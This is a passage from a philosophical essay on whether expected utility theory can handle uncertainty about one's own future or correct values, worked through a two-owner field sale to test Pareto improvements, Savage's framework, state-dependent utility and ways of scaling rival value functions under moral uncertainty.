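# Can Expected Utility Handle Uncertain Values? The Case of Pareto Improvements

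## The question and the concepts it needs

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Economists and philosophers use the idea to identify changes that nobody has a self-interested reason to oppose. Most changes have uncertain results, so people often apply the idea to expectations. A change is a Pareto improvement in expectation if it raises at least one party's expected utility and lowers nobody's. Calculating expected utility is familiar when the parties are unsure about facts, such as the weather or a price. It is much less clear what to calculate when a party is unsure about values, meaning what it wants, will want, or ought to want.

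Suppose Ann and Ben own a field and have an offer for it. Ben would gain 5 from the sale. Ann knows the price and everything else about the deal, but she does not know what she will care about later in life. She may come to care about income, and then the sale is worth +10 to her. Or she may come to care about the land, and then the sale is worth −6. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. (All these figures count from keeping the field, which is zero for both owners.) Her average is

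½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = +2.

Ben expects to gain 5 and Ann expects to gain 2, so the sale looks like a Pareto improvement in expectation. Is Ann's expected gain of 2 enough to support that claim?

On one view it is, because what Ann will value is one more thing she doesn't know, and she should average over it as she would over next year's rainfall. The opposing views start from the fact that +10 and −6 come from two different value functions. A value function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by one standard, and Ann has two possible ones, an income function and a land function. She may need more than probabilities to average across them. Or perhaps she should not average at all, but should look for a fair bargain between them, or sell only if selling is no worse by either function, a condition this sale fails.

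### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry with free hands has utility 10, being dry but carrying the umbrella 5, and being wet 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would rank the same, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Applying expected utility therefore requires knowing how large the gaps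 between outcomes are as well as how the outcomes rank.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured those gaps by the gambles a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences and predict the same choices.

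Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes this general. It concerns a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome between a worse and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.
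- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their ranking.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Any other function that represents these preferences in this way has the form au + b, with a greater than zero. The constant b moves the zero and a changes the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. So we can meaningfully say that the utility gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the gap from Bangkok to Cardiff, but "Bangkok is worth 4" has no meaning until someone picks a zero and a unit.

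Independence is the axiom people dispute most readily. Many people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and they see nothing irrational in doing so. But most of the arguments about Ann are between people who accept expected utility for ordinary risks and disagree about how far it extends beyond them.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with numbered tickets. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His starting point is a set of states of the world, one of which is actual, and a set of acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella assigns "wet" to rain and "dry and free" to no rain. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts obey his axioms, they fix both a unique probability for each state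 and a utility function, again free in its zero and unit, such that the person ranks each act f by

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

One of those axioms, State Neutrality, requires that learning which state is actual not change how a person ranks the outcomes. Ann violates it if we treat her later values as the state and "money instead of the field" as an outcome, because she ranks that outcome above keeping the field in one state and below it in the other. Her case therefore does not fit Savage's framework as it stands, and anyone who wants to average over her values has to redescribe the outcomes or change the axiom.

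Decision theorists usually take an outcome to have more utility for a person if the person prefers it. John Broome instead uses utility to measure which outcome is objectively better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing in the formalism rules this out. Someone who is unsure what she prefers or what is good can therefore use the same arithmetic.

### What the Pareto test needs, and when to apply it

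An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, gives the example of a group who have divided a large basket of fruit, with each person getting, for instance, an apple, two peaches and a dozen cherries. If they can swap fruit so that some enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less, then according to the principle they should do so, and keep swapping until no such exchange remains. The swapping can end in many different distributions.

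The test owes much of its standing to the fact that it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Ann's utilities come only from her own preferences and Ben's only from his, so nothing makes a unit of hers equal to a unit of his. Two people may rank the three holidays identically and accept the same gambles over them, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Adding up gains across people requires settling how their units compare. Lionel Robbins's work of 1932 encouraged economists to keep such value judgements out of their science. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he explained in 1981 that he thought the comparisons useful and necessary and had only wanted to make clear that they were normative.

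A Pareto improvement needs no such comparison, because only the sign of each party's change counts. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a hundred raises his gain from the sale from 5 to 500, but it is still a gain. However, the test cannot settle whether a change is good if it makes anyone worse off, however small the loss and however large the benefit to others. It also does not take into account how unequal the result is.

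With Ann the advantage is partly lost, because the test now requires a comparison within one person like the one economists were glad to avoid between people. The test still needs only the sign of her change, but that sign depends on how much a gain by her income function counts against a loss by her land function. The unit of each function can be chosen independently, so changing just one unit can turn her +2 into a loss.

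The verdict also depends on when one makes the judgement. Economists distinguish three stages:

- Ex ante, nobody has learned anything yet. Ann expects +2 and Ben expects +5, and the sale passes.
- At the interim stage, each party has learned its own private information but not the other's. If Ann has found that she cares about the land, she now expects −6, and the sale fails, even though Ben knows no more than before.
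- Ex post, all the uncertainty is over. Suppose Ben's 5 was itself an average, of 12 if the buyer pays in full and −2 if the buyer defaults on part of the price, with equal chances. At the interim stage he would still expect 5. Ex post he may turn out to have lost by the sale whatever Ann has come to value.

If a change benefits every party whatever private information each one turns out to have, it also benefits every party on average, as long as each party forms its later expectations by updating its earlier ones. The reverse is not always true, as Ann's sale shows. More changes therefore count as improvements ex ante than at the interim stage, so fewer arrangements are Pareto-optimal ex ante.

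Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency. The concepts differ in the stage at which a decision rule is judged and in whether they account for people's incentives to misreport what they privately know. The paper gives an example in which everyone might reject a rule that is efficient given those incentives. So a claim that an arrangement is "efficient" or "a Pareto improvement" is incomplete until it specifies a stage, even when there is no doubt about the parties' values.

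### The Nash bargaining solution

If the owners can also divide the price of the field in different ways, many divisions may leave both of them better off than no sale, and none of these need be a Pareto improvement on the others. Choosing among them requires a further rule. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set each party's utility at zero if they fail to agree. He then showed that a few conditions single out the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

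His example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them. Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56.

The second bargain has the larger sum, 18 against 17, but the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Tripling Jack's utilities changes nothing about what he wants, yet it raises the second bargain's sum to 26 and the first's to 27, which reverses their order. The products become 168 for the second and 180 for the first, so the first bargain still has the larger product.

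Besides this freedom of units, Nash assumed that the parties do not settle for a bargain when another would leave both better off, that they gain equally when their positions are symmetrical, and that taking away options they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference. The proof is short:

1. Choose units so that the bargain with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1.
2. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the point (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and the parties can always agree on a lottery.
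3. The whole set of bargains therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2.
4. If every point of that square were available, symmetry and mutual benefit would select (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the real set removes only options the parties would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

Nash openly idealised his bargainers by assuming that each can accurately compare his own desires for different things and has full knowledge of the other's tastes. Ann and Ben do not fit this idealisation because neither knows what Ann's tastes will be.

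### Four kinds of value uncertainty

March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, describes rational choice as requiring two guesses, one about the consequences of an act and one about one's own future preferences. Ann has no trouble with the first. Uncertainty about future preferences is only one of several ways to be unsure about values, and the sale means something different under each.

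A person can be unsure what she values at present. The online essay *Value uncertainty* compares this problem to fitting a curve, because many sets of values are consistent with the same behaviour. Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes above extra years of life, or may not know what smoking does. People face the same problem when they try to work out their own values. If Ann were unsure in this way, she would already care about either income or the land, but could not tell which. Observing more of her own choices, in more varied circumstances, could help her.

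A person can also be uncertain about which values are correct. Ann might know exactly what she wants and still wonder whether land has a worth that its owners ought to respect. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty when the values are moral. Someone who denies that there are moral facts will not have the problem in this form, but *Value uncertainty* describes closely related problems. One can be unsure what one would value with better information (a person indifferent to octopuses might care about them after learning some neurology) or after long and careful reflection.

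A person can also be unsure which values she will hold in the future. People's values change when they learn more, but also because of misinformation, persuasion, hormones and the approach of old age, so later values are not necessarily wiser.

Finally, people can be uncertain about what others value. Ben has to guess at Ann's values and, unlike Ann, has to consider that she may be misstating them to get a better deal. If Ann cared only about money, she might still claim to be deeply attached to the land and hold out for a larger share of the price.

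Having conflicting values is different from all of these. A person may care about both welfare and people's rights and be quite certain that she does. If Ann cared about both income and land in this way, the one-half she assigns to each would measure how much it matters to her, not a probability.

In the example, Ann is unsure which values she will come to hold, and Ben is unsure about someone else's later values. Ann's 1/2 is a forecast that she could improve by asking how people like her have changed as they grew older, and in time she will find out which values she holds. If she were instead unsure whether land has a worth that owners ought to respect, the table of gains and losses could stay the same, but the 1/2 would be her credence in a claim about what matters. She would not learn whether that claim was true just by growing older.

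## Treating unknown values as part of the state of the world

If Ann can forecast her later values, she might as well forecast them together with everything else she does not know. Savage's states usually describe such things as rain or prices, but a state can also include a description of what Ann cares about in it. This is the standard treatment of unknown values. It has four steps:

1. List the possible worlds w, meaning the relevant facts, and the possible value functions v. A state is a pair (w, v).
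2. Give each pair a probability P(w, v), so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Give each outcome a utility u(outcome, v), which depends on the values as well as on the outcome.
4. Average over the pairs. If act f leads to outcome f(w) in world w, then EU(f) is the sum of P(w, v) × u(f(w), v) over all pairs.

So far Ann has been unsure only about her values. Suppose she is also unsure whether the buyer will pay in full, and that the sale would be worth this much to her:

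| | Buyer pays in full | Buyer defaults on part |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cares about income | +14 | +6 |
| Ann cares about the land | −4 | −8 |

If all four pairs are equally likely, her average is +2, as before. But they may not be, since a recession might make the buyer more likely to default and Ann more likely to care about income. Suppose the pairs in which she cares about income have probabilities of 0.2 (full payment) and 0.3 (default), and those in which she cares about the land have probabilities of 0.3 (full payment) and 0.2 (default). Each value and each fact still has a probability of 1/2 on its own, but the average falls to 1.8. Anyone who dealt with the price and the values separately would miss this drop.

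### The case for a single average

One argument for this treatment is that what people value is a fact about them. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, describe this view with the example of a car. Its worth to a buyer depends on its speed, safety and comfort, but also on the buyer's tastes, needs and driving skills, and one can be as unsure about the buyer as about the car. One can also be unsure about one's own tastes when an act, such as Ann's sale, has consequences so far ahead that those tastes may have changed by then.

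Another argument is consistency. Suppose Ann would accept an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 6 when the uncertainty is about the price. If she refuses the same gamble when the uncertainty is about her values, she needs a reason for the difference. If she has one procedure for facts and another for values, she must also decide which to apply first when both are unknown, whereas a single average over pairs of facts and values requires no such decision.

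The treatment also needs no new axioms. John Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who does not know which member of society he will turn out to be. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that this closely resembles uncertainty about values. The observer compares lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and a person, where each pair means facing that outcome as that person. If we replace the persons with Ann's possible later selves, the prizes become pairs such as "the field is sold and Ann cares about the land". If her preferences over these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, their theorem gives her a utility function with one zero and one unit for the whole table, which puts her +10 and −6 on a common scale.

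Even people who think uncertainty about values differs in kind from uncertainty about facts can accept much of this. Bradley and Drechsler take no side on that question, but they say that decision theory needs no revision if a person can still make precise judgements about how good things are. Someone unsure which of two goods is better may prefer a few of each to a lot of one. Her utilities for the bundles will reflect this preference, and she should still maximise expected utility.

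### What choices cannot reveal

The lotteries that put Ann's values on one scale are imaginary, because nobody can offer her a lottery whose prize is a change of character. Other people can only observe which deals she accepts. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed that a person's bets reveal how probable she thinks an event is, and Savage's theorem seemed to make this precise. But the inference from bets to probabilities fails when utility may depend on the state of the world.

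In Ann's average, each probability is always multiplied by a utility. With credences of 1/2 and 1/2 and utilities of 10 and −6, the products are 5 and −3. The products are the same if she gives income values a 1/4 chance and land values a 3/4 chance, and the sale is worth 20 to her in the first case and −4 in the second. If we rescale her utilities for every other deal in the same way, doubling them in the income state and multiplying them by 2/3 in the land state, both descriptions imply the same choice in every case. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she thinks she is unlikely to care about income, or thinks it quite likely but gives that possibility less weight.

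The same can be done with any other probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, writes it as an identity. If p and q are two probabilities for a state, then

p × u = q × (p/q × u),

so an observer can replace p by q and correct the utility by the factor p/q.

The problem extends beyond people like Ann, whose ranking of outcomes reverses between states, to people who satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Baccelli shows this with an example of two currencies, following *State-Dependent Utilities*. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a crown buys one mark if a certain event happens and half a mark if it doesn't. Someone is indifferent between getting 100 crowns if the event happens and getting 100 crowns if it doesn't. If a crown is worth the same to her either way, she must think the event has a probability of 1/2. If instead a mark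 is worth the same to her either way, her probability must be 1/3, because the first bet pays 100 marks and the second pays 50, and 1/3 × 100 = 2/3 × 50. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only on the convention that utility does not vary with the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, stresses that this convention has no consequences for choice.

How much does this matter to a claim of Pareto improvement? If Ann already knows which deals she would accept, perhaps not very much. Her expected gain is +2 on both descriptions, and the Pareto test needs only the sign. But suppose an adviser shows her a good study in which only a quarter of people like her come to care about income. If her credences were 1/2 and 1/2, she should now revise her expected gain to

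¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−6) = −2,

and the sale is no longer a Pareto improvement in expectation. If her credences were already 1/4 and 3/4, the study tells her nothing new and the gain is still +2. So anyone who wants to combine Ann's utilities with better probabilities has to separate the two first.

It would help to ask Ann a hypothetical question: at what probability r of coming to care about income would selling and keeping the field be equally good? Her answer should be 3/8 if her utilities are 10 and −6, and 1/6 if they are 20 and −4. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) derives probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. A later note with the same title adds preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome. My question to Ann would elicit similar preferences if she could answer it reliably.

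Whether hypothetical questions guarantee a unique answer depends on which questions are asked. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, a system that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983 does not guarantee one because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does.

Jacques Drèze, another economist, found a way to avoid hypothetical questions if people can influence which state comes about. Suppose Ann could move to the city without expense or inconvenience, and that this would raise her chance of caring about income from 1/2 to 3/5. With utilities of 10 and −6, the products for the sale become 6 and −2.4. To get the same products from 20 and −4, an observer would need probabilities of 3/10 and 3/5, which add up to only 9/10. If Ann chooses between deals with and without the move, the second description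 no longer fits her choices. Baccelli points out that the method assumes her utility in each state does not also depend on which act she chooses.

Drèze thought that influence of this kind was necessary. Baccelli argues that it isn't, because some alternatives to expected utility have a similar effect. For example, a cautious person might consider several sets of probabilities and rate each act by its lowest expected utility. The probabilities used to rate an act then vary from act to act, much as they do when Ann moves. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, also finds that beliefs and utilities can often be identified once one departs from expected utility. But these results do little to help defenders of the standard treatment, who want to keep expected utility.

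### Does value uncertainty fit Savage's framework?

Dietrich and Jabarian claim that value uncertainty does not reduce to Savage's framework, or even to ordinary state-dependent utility. Their case is partly conceptual, since a health authority, for example, might know every effect of compulsory vaccination and still not know how to weigh people's health against their freedom to refuse. Their formal argument, according to a summary of the 2018 version of their paper, is that a state containing information about values already determines the utility of every consequence.

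Rain makes an umbrella more valuable but doesn't determine by how much, so two walkers who agree about the chance of rain can disagree about that. If a state instead includes the claim that the land function is correct, and that function assigns the sale a value of −6, anyone who accepts this description has no utility judgement left to make. Decision theory normally treats beliefs and values as independent, and Dietrich and Jabarian object that this approach would reduce values to beliefs.

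They are right about Savage's own theorem, because Ann's reversal between income and land violates State Neutrality. She could try to restore the axiom by distinguishing "money she wants" from "money she regrets", but the theorem would then require her to have preferences over every assignment of these outcomes to states, including one that gives her money she regrets in a state where she cares only about income. *A Note on States and Acts* considers three approaches to such incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

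The claim about state-dependent utility is less convincing, at least in Ann's case. Karni and Schmeidler do not restrict how a person's rankings in different states relate to one another, so they allow a complete reversal. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, also extend Savage's theory to state-dependent utilities. A defender can reply that the state specifies only a psychological fact, namely which values Ann will hold. "Ann cares about the land" is compatible with both −6 and −4, so how much a loss by those values should count is a further judgement, and belief and utility remain separate.

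The identification problem arises only because they are separate. If the state fixed the utilities at 10 and −6, an observer could recover Ann's credences by dividing the products 5 and −3 by those utilities. So the two objections cannot both apply fully to the same table.

The reply is weaker when the question is which values are correct. If each possible moral theory comes with its own numbers on a shared scale, the utilities just repeat what is already in the state. The defender can still say that state-dependent utility may be any function of outcome and state, including one that copies its numbers from the state. Expected utility can then still be calculated, but utility no longer has an independent role in the calculation.

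Another limitation is that the table can only represent value functions that rate a risky option by the average utility of its outcomes, because each cell contains the utility of a single outcome. Dietrich and Jabarian allow other value functions, such as a risk-averse one that rates an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1 instead of 2. They prove that their several versions of expected value always agree if and only if the person is certain that the correct value function rates options by averaging.

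Bradley and Drechsler argue that one can often turn uncertainty about values into uncertainty about facts, but only by making it more severe. Ann may be able to assign reasonable probabilities to how people's interests change with age, but it is much harder to assign a precise probability to land having a worth that its owners ought to respect. They recommend using a set of utility functions for such severe uncertainty. They also doubt that there is always a fact to discover. Someone choosing between the violin and fencing will come to appreciate the skills of whichever she takes up, so her later tastes depend on the choice they are supposed to guide.

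### Two ways to fill in the table

Even someone who accepts the standard treatment has to decide what goes in the cells. In Ann's original problem, with no doubt about payment, there are two states and two value functions, which makes four possible entries for the sale:

| | State in which Ann cares about income | State in which Ann cares about the land |
|---|---|---|
| By the income function | +10 | +10 |
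| By the land function | −6 | −6 |

The standard treatment evaluates each state by the values Ann holds in it, so it uses only the +10 at the top left and the −6 at the bottom right. Similarly, when Harsanyi's observer considers facing an outcome as a particular person, he evaluates it by that person's tastes. The alternative is to apply each value function to every state, including states in which Ann does not hold it. The sale then has an expected value of +10 by the income function and −6 by the land function.

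Which is appropriate depends on what the land function represents. If it measures how content Ann will be, we have little reason to apply it to a future in which she has stopped caring about the land. But if it represents a concern for the land itself, ploughing up an old meadow is just as bad in a future where she no longer minds. People who make bequests to protect a place often seem to have this second kind of concern, since they want the place to survive whatever anyone later feels about it.

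In this example, weighting the two rows by Ann's credences gives +2 again, because the entries in each row are the same in both states. In Dietrich and Jabarian's model, the outcome likewise does not depend on which value function is correct, because they multiply the probability of each outcome by the credence in each function. Both methods therefore give the same result for value functions of the averaging form. The results can differ if an act's outcome depends on the values Ann turns out to hold.

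The second method also requires Ann to choose a rule for deciding based on two numbers, a gain of 10 by one function and a loss of 6 by the other. The first method gives her a single expected gain, which she can compare with Ben's 5.

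## A common scale, and the order in which averages are taken

Ann's expected gain of 2 depends on the units of her two value functions. Suppose she doubles every number in the land function. The function still recommends the same choices, but the sale is now worth −12 by it, and Ann's average is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−12) = −1.

Ben still expects to gain 5, but the sale is no longer a Pareto improvement in expectation. If we multiply the land function by k, Ann's average is 5 − 3k, which is negative when k exceeds 5/3 (about 1.67).

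In the standard treatment, Ann's preferences over imaginary lotteries fix k. But neither the axioms nor her two value functions determine what those preferences should be.

### Do possible values share a unit?

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected value across theories when the theories are comparable. Sceptics reply that theories are never, or almost never, comparable because each theory's unit is arbitrary.

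Sceptics also point to cases where the obvious exchange rate gives absurd results. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. The policy is an improvement under total utilitarianism, because total happiness rises, but not under average utilitarianism, because the average falls. If a unit of average happiness counts as much as a unit of total happiness, the gain is billions of times the loss. Someone who maximises expected value should then adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure that average utilitarianism is right.

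MacAskill and colleagues answer that people often compare the strength of different moral views and seem to make sense when they do. For example, we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, even though her old and new views are different value functions. They also don't accept that a theory should count for less because it makes the stakes very high. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected utility until physicists ruled it out, but this was no reason to pretend that the destruction of the planet would be less bad.

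Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that comparisons of value are possible only sometimes. One of his arguments treats each of us as many different people, separated by time but connected by continuity of experience. On that view, comparing Ann's possible later selves is like comparing different people, which we can sometimes do, at least roughly. This less clearly helps if Ann is unsure whether the land has a worth that its owners ought to respect, because how strongly a later Ann would feel about the land is then poor evidence of how much it matters.

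### Ways to set the scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that we treat the best available option as equally good by every theory, and the worst as equally bad. If Ann can only sell or keep the field, selling scores 1 by the income function and 0 by the land function, and keeping it scores the reverse. These scores don't depend on how much she would gain from the sale by the first function or lose by the second. With a credence of 1/2 in each function, Ann expects neither a gain nor a loss from selling. Ben expects to gain, so the sale just passes, but it would fail if Ann became even slightly more confident in the land function.

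They matter again once there is another option, though perhaps not in the right way. Suppose a quarry company makes a rival offer worth +20 by the income function and −30 by the land function. The original sale now gains 10/20 of the range by the income function and loses 6/30 by the land function, so Ann's average is +0.15. If the rival offer were worth +40 and −6 instead, the sale would gain 10/40 and lose 6/6, for an average of −0.375. So whether the sale is a Pareto improvement depends on the rival offer, even if nobody accepts it.

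We could avoid this by using the best and worst of all conceivable options. However, some value functions have no best or worst option, and MacAskill and colleagues show that the rule would also favour theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which every lie is as wrong as an act can be. The rule gives both theories the same range, so a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Under this rule, she should refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

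For theories that really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. In practice this means dividing each function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With the first quarry offer available, the standard deviations are about 8.2 for income and 13.0 for land, and Ann's average for the original sale is

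½ × 10/8.2 − ½ × 6/13.0 ≈ +0.38.

Their argument for using the variance starts from uniform functions, which give every option the same value and so have no influence on the choice. We can represent each value function as a point, with one coordinate for the value it gives each option. For a given set of options, the distance from this point to the nearest uniform function is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. Equalising the variances therefore puts all the value functions at the same distance from a function with no influence, which is one way to make precise the idea that equally credible theories should have equal influence.

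But the variance depends on how we count options. In an example from the book, one theory assigns four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If we split the last option into two versions that don't differ in any way that matters, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so we have to rescale the theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, and that splitting an option also splits its size. Gustafsson (2022) objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this does not help when a duplicate of an existing option becomes available, since it adds to the total size of options of that kind.

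Equalising range or variance also ignores what the theories are about. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures. A world with 100 humans has a value of 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. It seems obvious that the theories agree about the humans. But if we equalise the ranges, the 500 becomes 100, and the value of the same 100 humans on the second theory falls to 20. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend using equal variance to make decisions only when there is no true comparison between the theories.

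In the animal case, we could set the scale by the value of human lives, which the theories share. Ann might similarly use her daughter's health, if she expects to care about it to the same extent whatever else she comes to value. If the sale is as good as ten extra months of her daughter's health by the income function, and as bad as losing six months by the land function, the +10 and −6 already have a common unit.

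The difficulty is knowing when two functions really share something. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for places where theories agree, and Sepielli made this precise. If two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, we should treat those differences as equal in size across the theories. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show that the rule contradicts itself in this case:

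1. Suppose that saving a person gives her nine more years, and that the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length.
2. If she is 16, saving her is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.
3. If she is 64, saving her is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.)

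Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of this objection. For Ann, the objection means that finding the same proportions in both functions is not enough. She also has to judge that her daughter's health would matter equally to her in both cases.

A third value function can sometimes put the other two on a common scale. If Ann thinks she may come to care about both income and land, and knows the rate at which she would then trade one for the other, she could use that rate when she is unsure which she will care about. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who does this with pleasure and achievement, and see nothing irrational in it. They also describe someone who is certain that the two would be incomparable even if both were valuable. It would be odd to tell her that they become comparable once she is unsure which has value.

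MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale, on which value comes in absolute amounts and every theory assigns amounts of the same kind. Two theories can then rank all options and lotteries identically even though everything matters more on one of them. For example, someone who used to think human welfare ten times as valuable as animal welfare may come to think them equal. She could conclude that animals matter more than she thought or that humans matter less, and only the second would be a reason for disappointment.

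Gustafsson is willing to grant such a scale for the sake of argument, but he doubts that it would help. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support its ranking of options but not any particular amount of value, so we have no reason to favour one version over another that makes everything matter twice as much. With a universal scale, Ann would need to know how probable each value of k is, rather than what k is. If k = 1 and k = 2 are equally likely, her average is +0.5. If she gives k = 2 a probability of 3/4, the average is −0.25. Whether the sale passes again depends on a number for which she may have no evidence.

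### Following the most credible theory

Ann may not need a scale. In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most credible. The rule requires no exchange rate, and it describes what many people do when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. They also claimed that someone who follows the rule never makes a series of choices that leaves her worse off than she could have been, unless her favoured theory has that fault itself.

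A common objection is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an act is worth 5 by the slightly more credible theory and 1 by its rival, and the alternative is worth 4 by both. The rule recommends the act because it gains 1 by the first theory, even though it loses 3 by a theory that is almost as credible. But the claim that the loss is larger than the gain assumes that the two theories have the same unit, which a defender of the rule denies.

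Gustafsson now rejects the rule because of an objection that involves no such comparison. His example concerns two moral theories, but it works equally well with Ann's two value functions. She gives each a credence of 1/2 and knows she will soon receive news that raises one credence to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4. She will then choose between a cautious deal worth 4 by both functions and a bold deal worth 5 by the function whose credence rose and 1 by the other.

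If she follows her more credible function, she will always choose the bold deal. Suppose the income function is in fact the right one. The chance that the news will favour it is 0.6, so the policy of always choosing the bold deal has an expected value of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The calculation for the land function is the same. Always choosing the cautious deal is worth 4 under either function, so Ann can be certain that her policy is worse in expectation whichever function is right.

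Equal range and equal variance fail in the same way if Ann applies them only to the options in front of her, because with two options they also recommend whichever option the more credible function favours. She could avoid the result by choosing a policy before the news arrives and keeping to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring evidence about her values, and that the earlier moment has no special authority over her later choices. The size of the stakes in this example depends on the news, which may seem artificial. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated version without that feature.

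Maximising expected value avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the functions stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that this may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless rationality requires being certain of one's moral theory. I think this gives Ann a good reason to choose some k and keep to it. But the sale is a Pareto improvement only if k is below 10/6, and the argument gives her no reason to choose such a k over a higher one. She could also accept a range of scales, but then she would no longer have a single expected gain.

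### Averaging over values or over outcomes

Even with an undisputed scale, expected value can have more than one meaning. Suppose a lottery pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. One value function assigns it 50, while another, which is risk-averse, assigns it 25. Both assign any sure sum its face value, so they have a common scale. Harris uses the same idea to compare theories about risk, since they can assign the same values to sure outcomes and differ only on risky ones.

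If a party gives each function a credence of 1/2, the average of the two ratings is 37.5. But if she averages over the final outcomes, which both functions rate at 0 and 100, she gets 50. Suppose she has a sure 40, and a proposal would replace it with the lottery and benefit everyone else. She expects to lose 2.5 by the first method and gain 10 by the second, so the proposal is a Pareto improvement in expectation only if she averages over outcomes.

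Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish four methods. Let a(x) be the probability of outcome x under option a, and C(v) the credence in value function v. A value prospect is a list of possible values with their probabilities. For example, "4 or 0 with equal chances" is a value prospect, whether the uncertainty is about the outcome or about how good it is. A value function assigns a value prospect the same value it assigns an option that yields those values with those probabilities.

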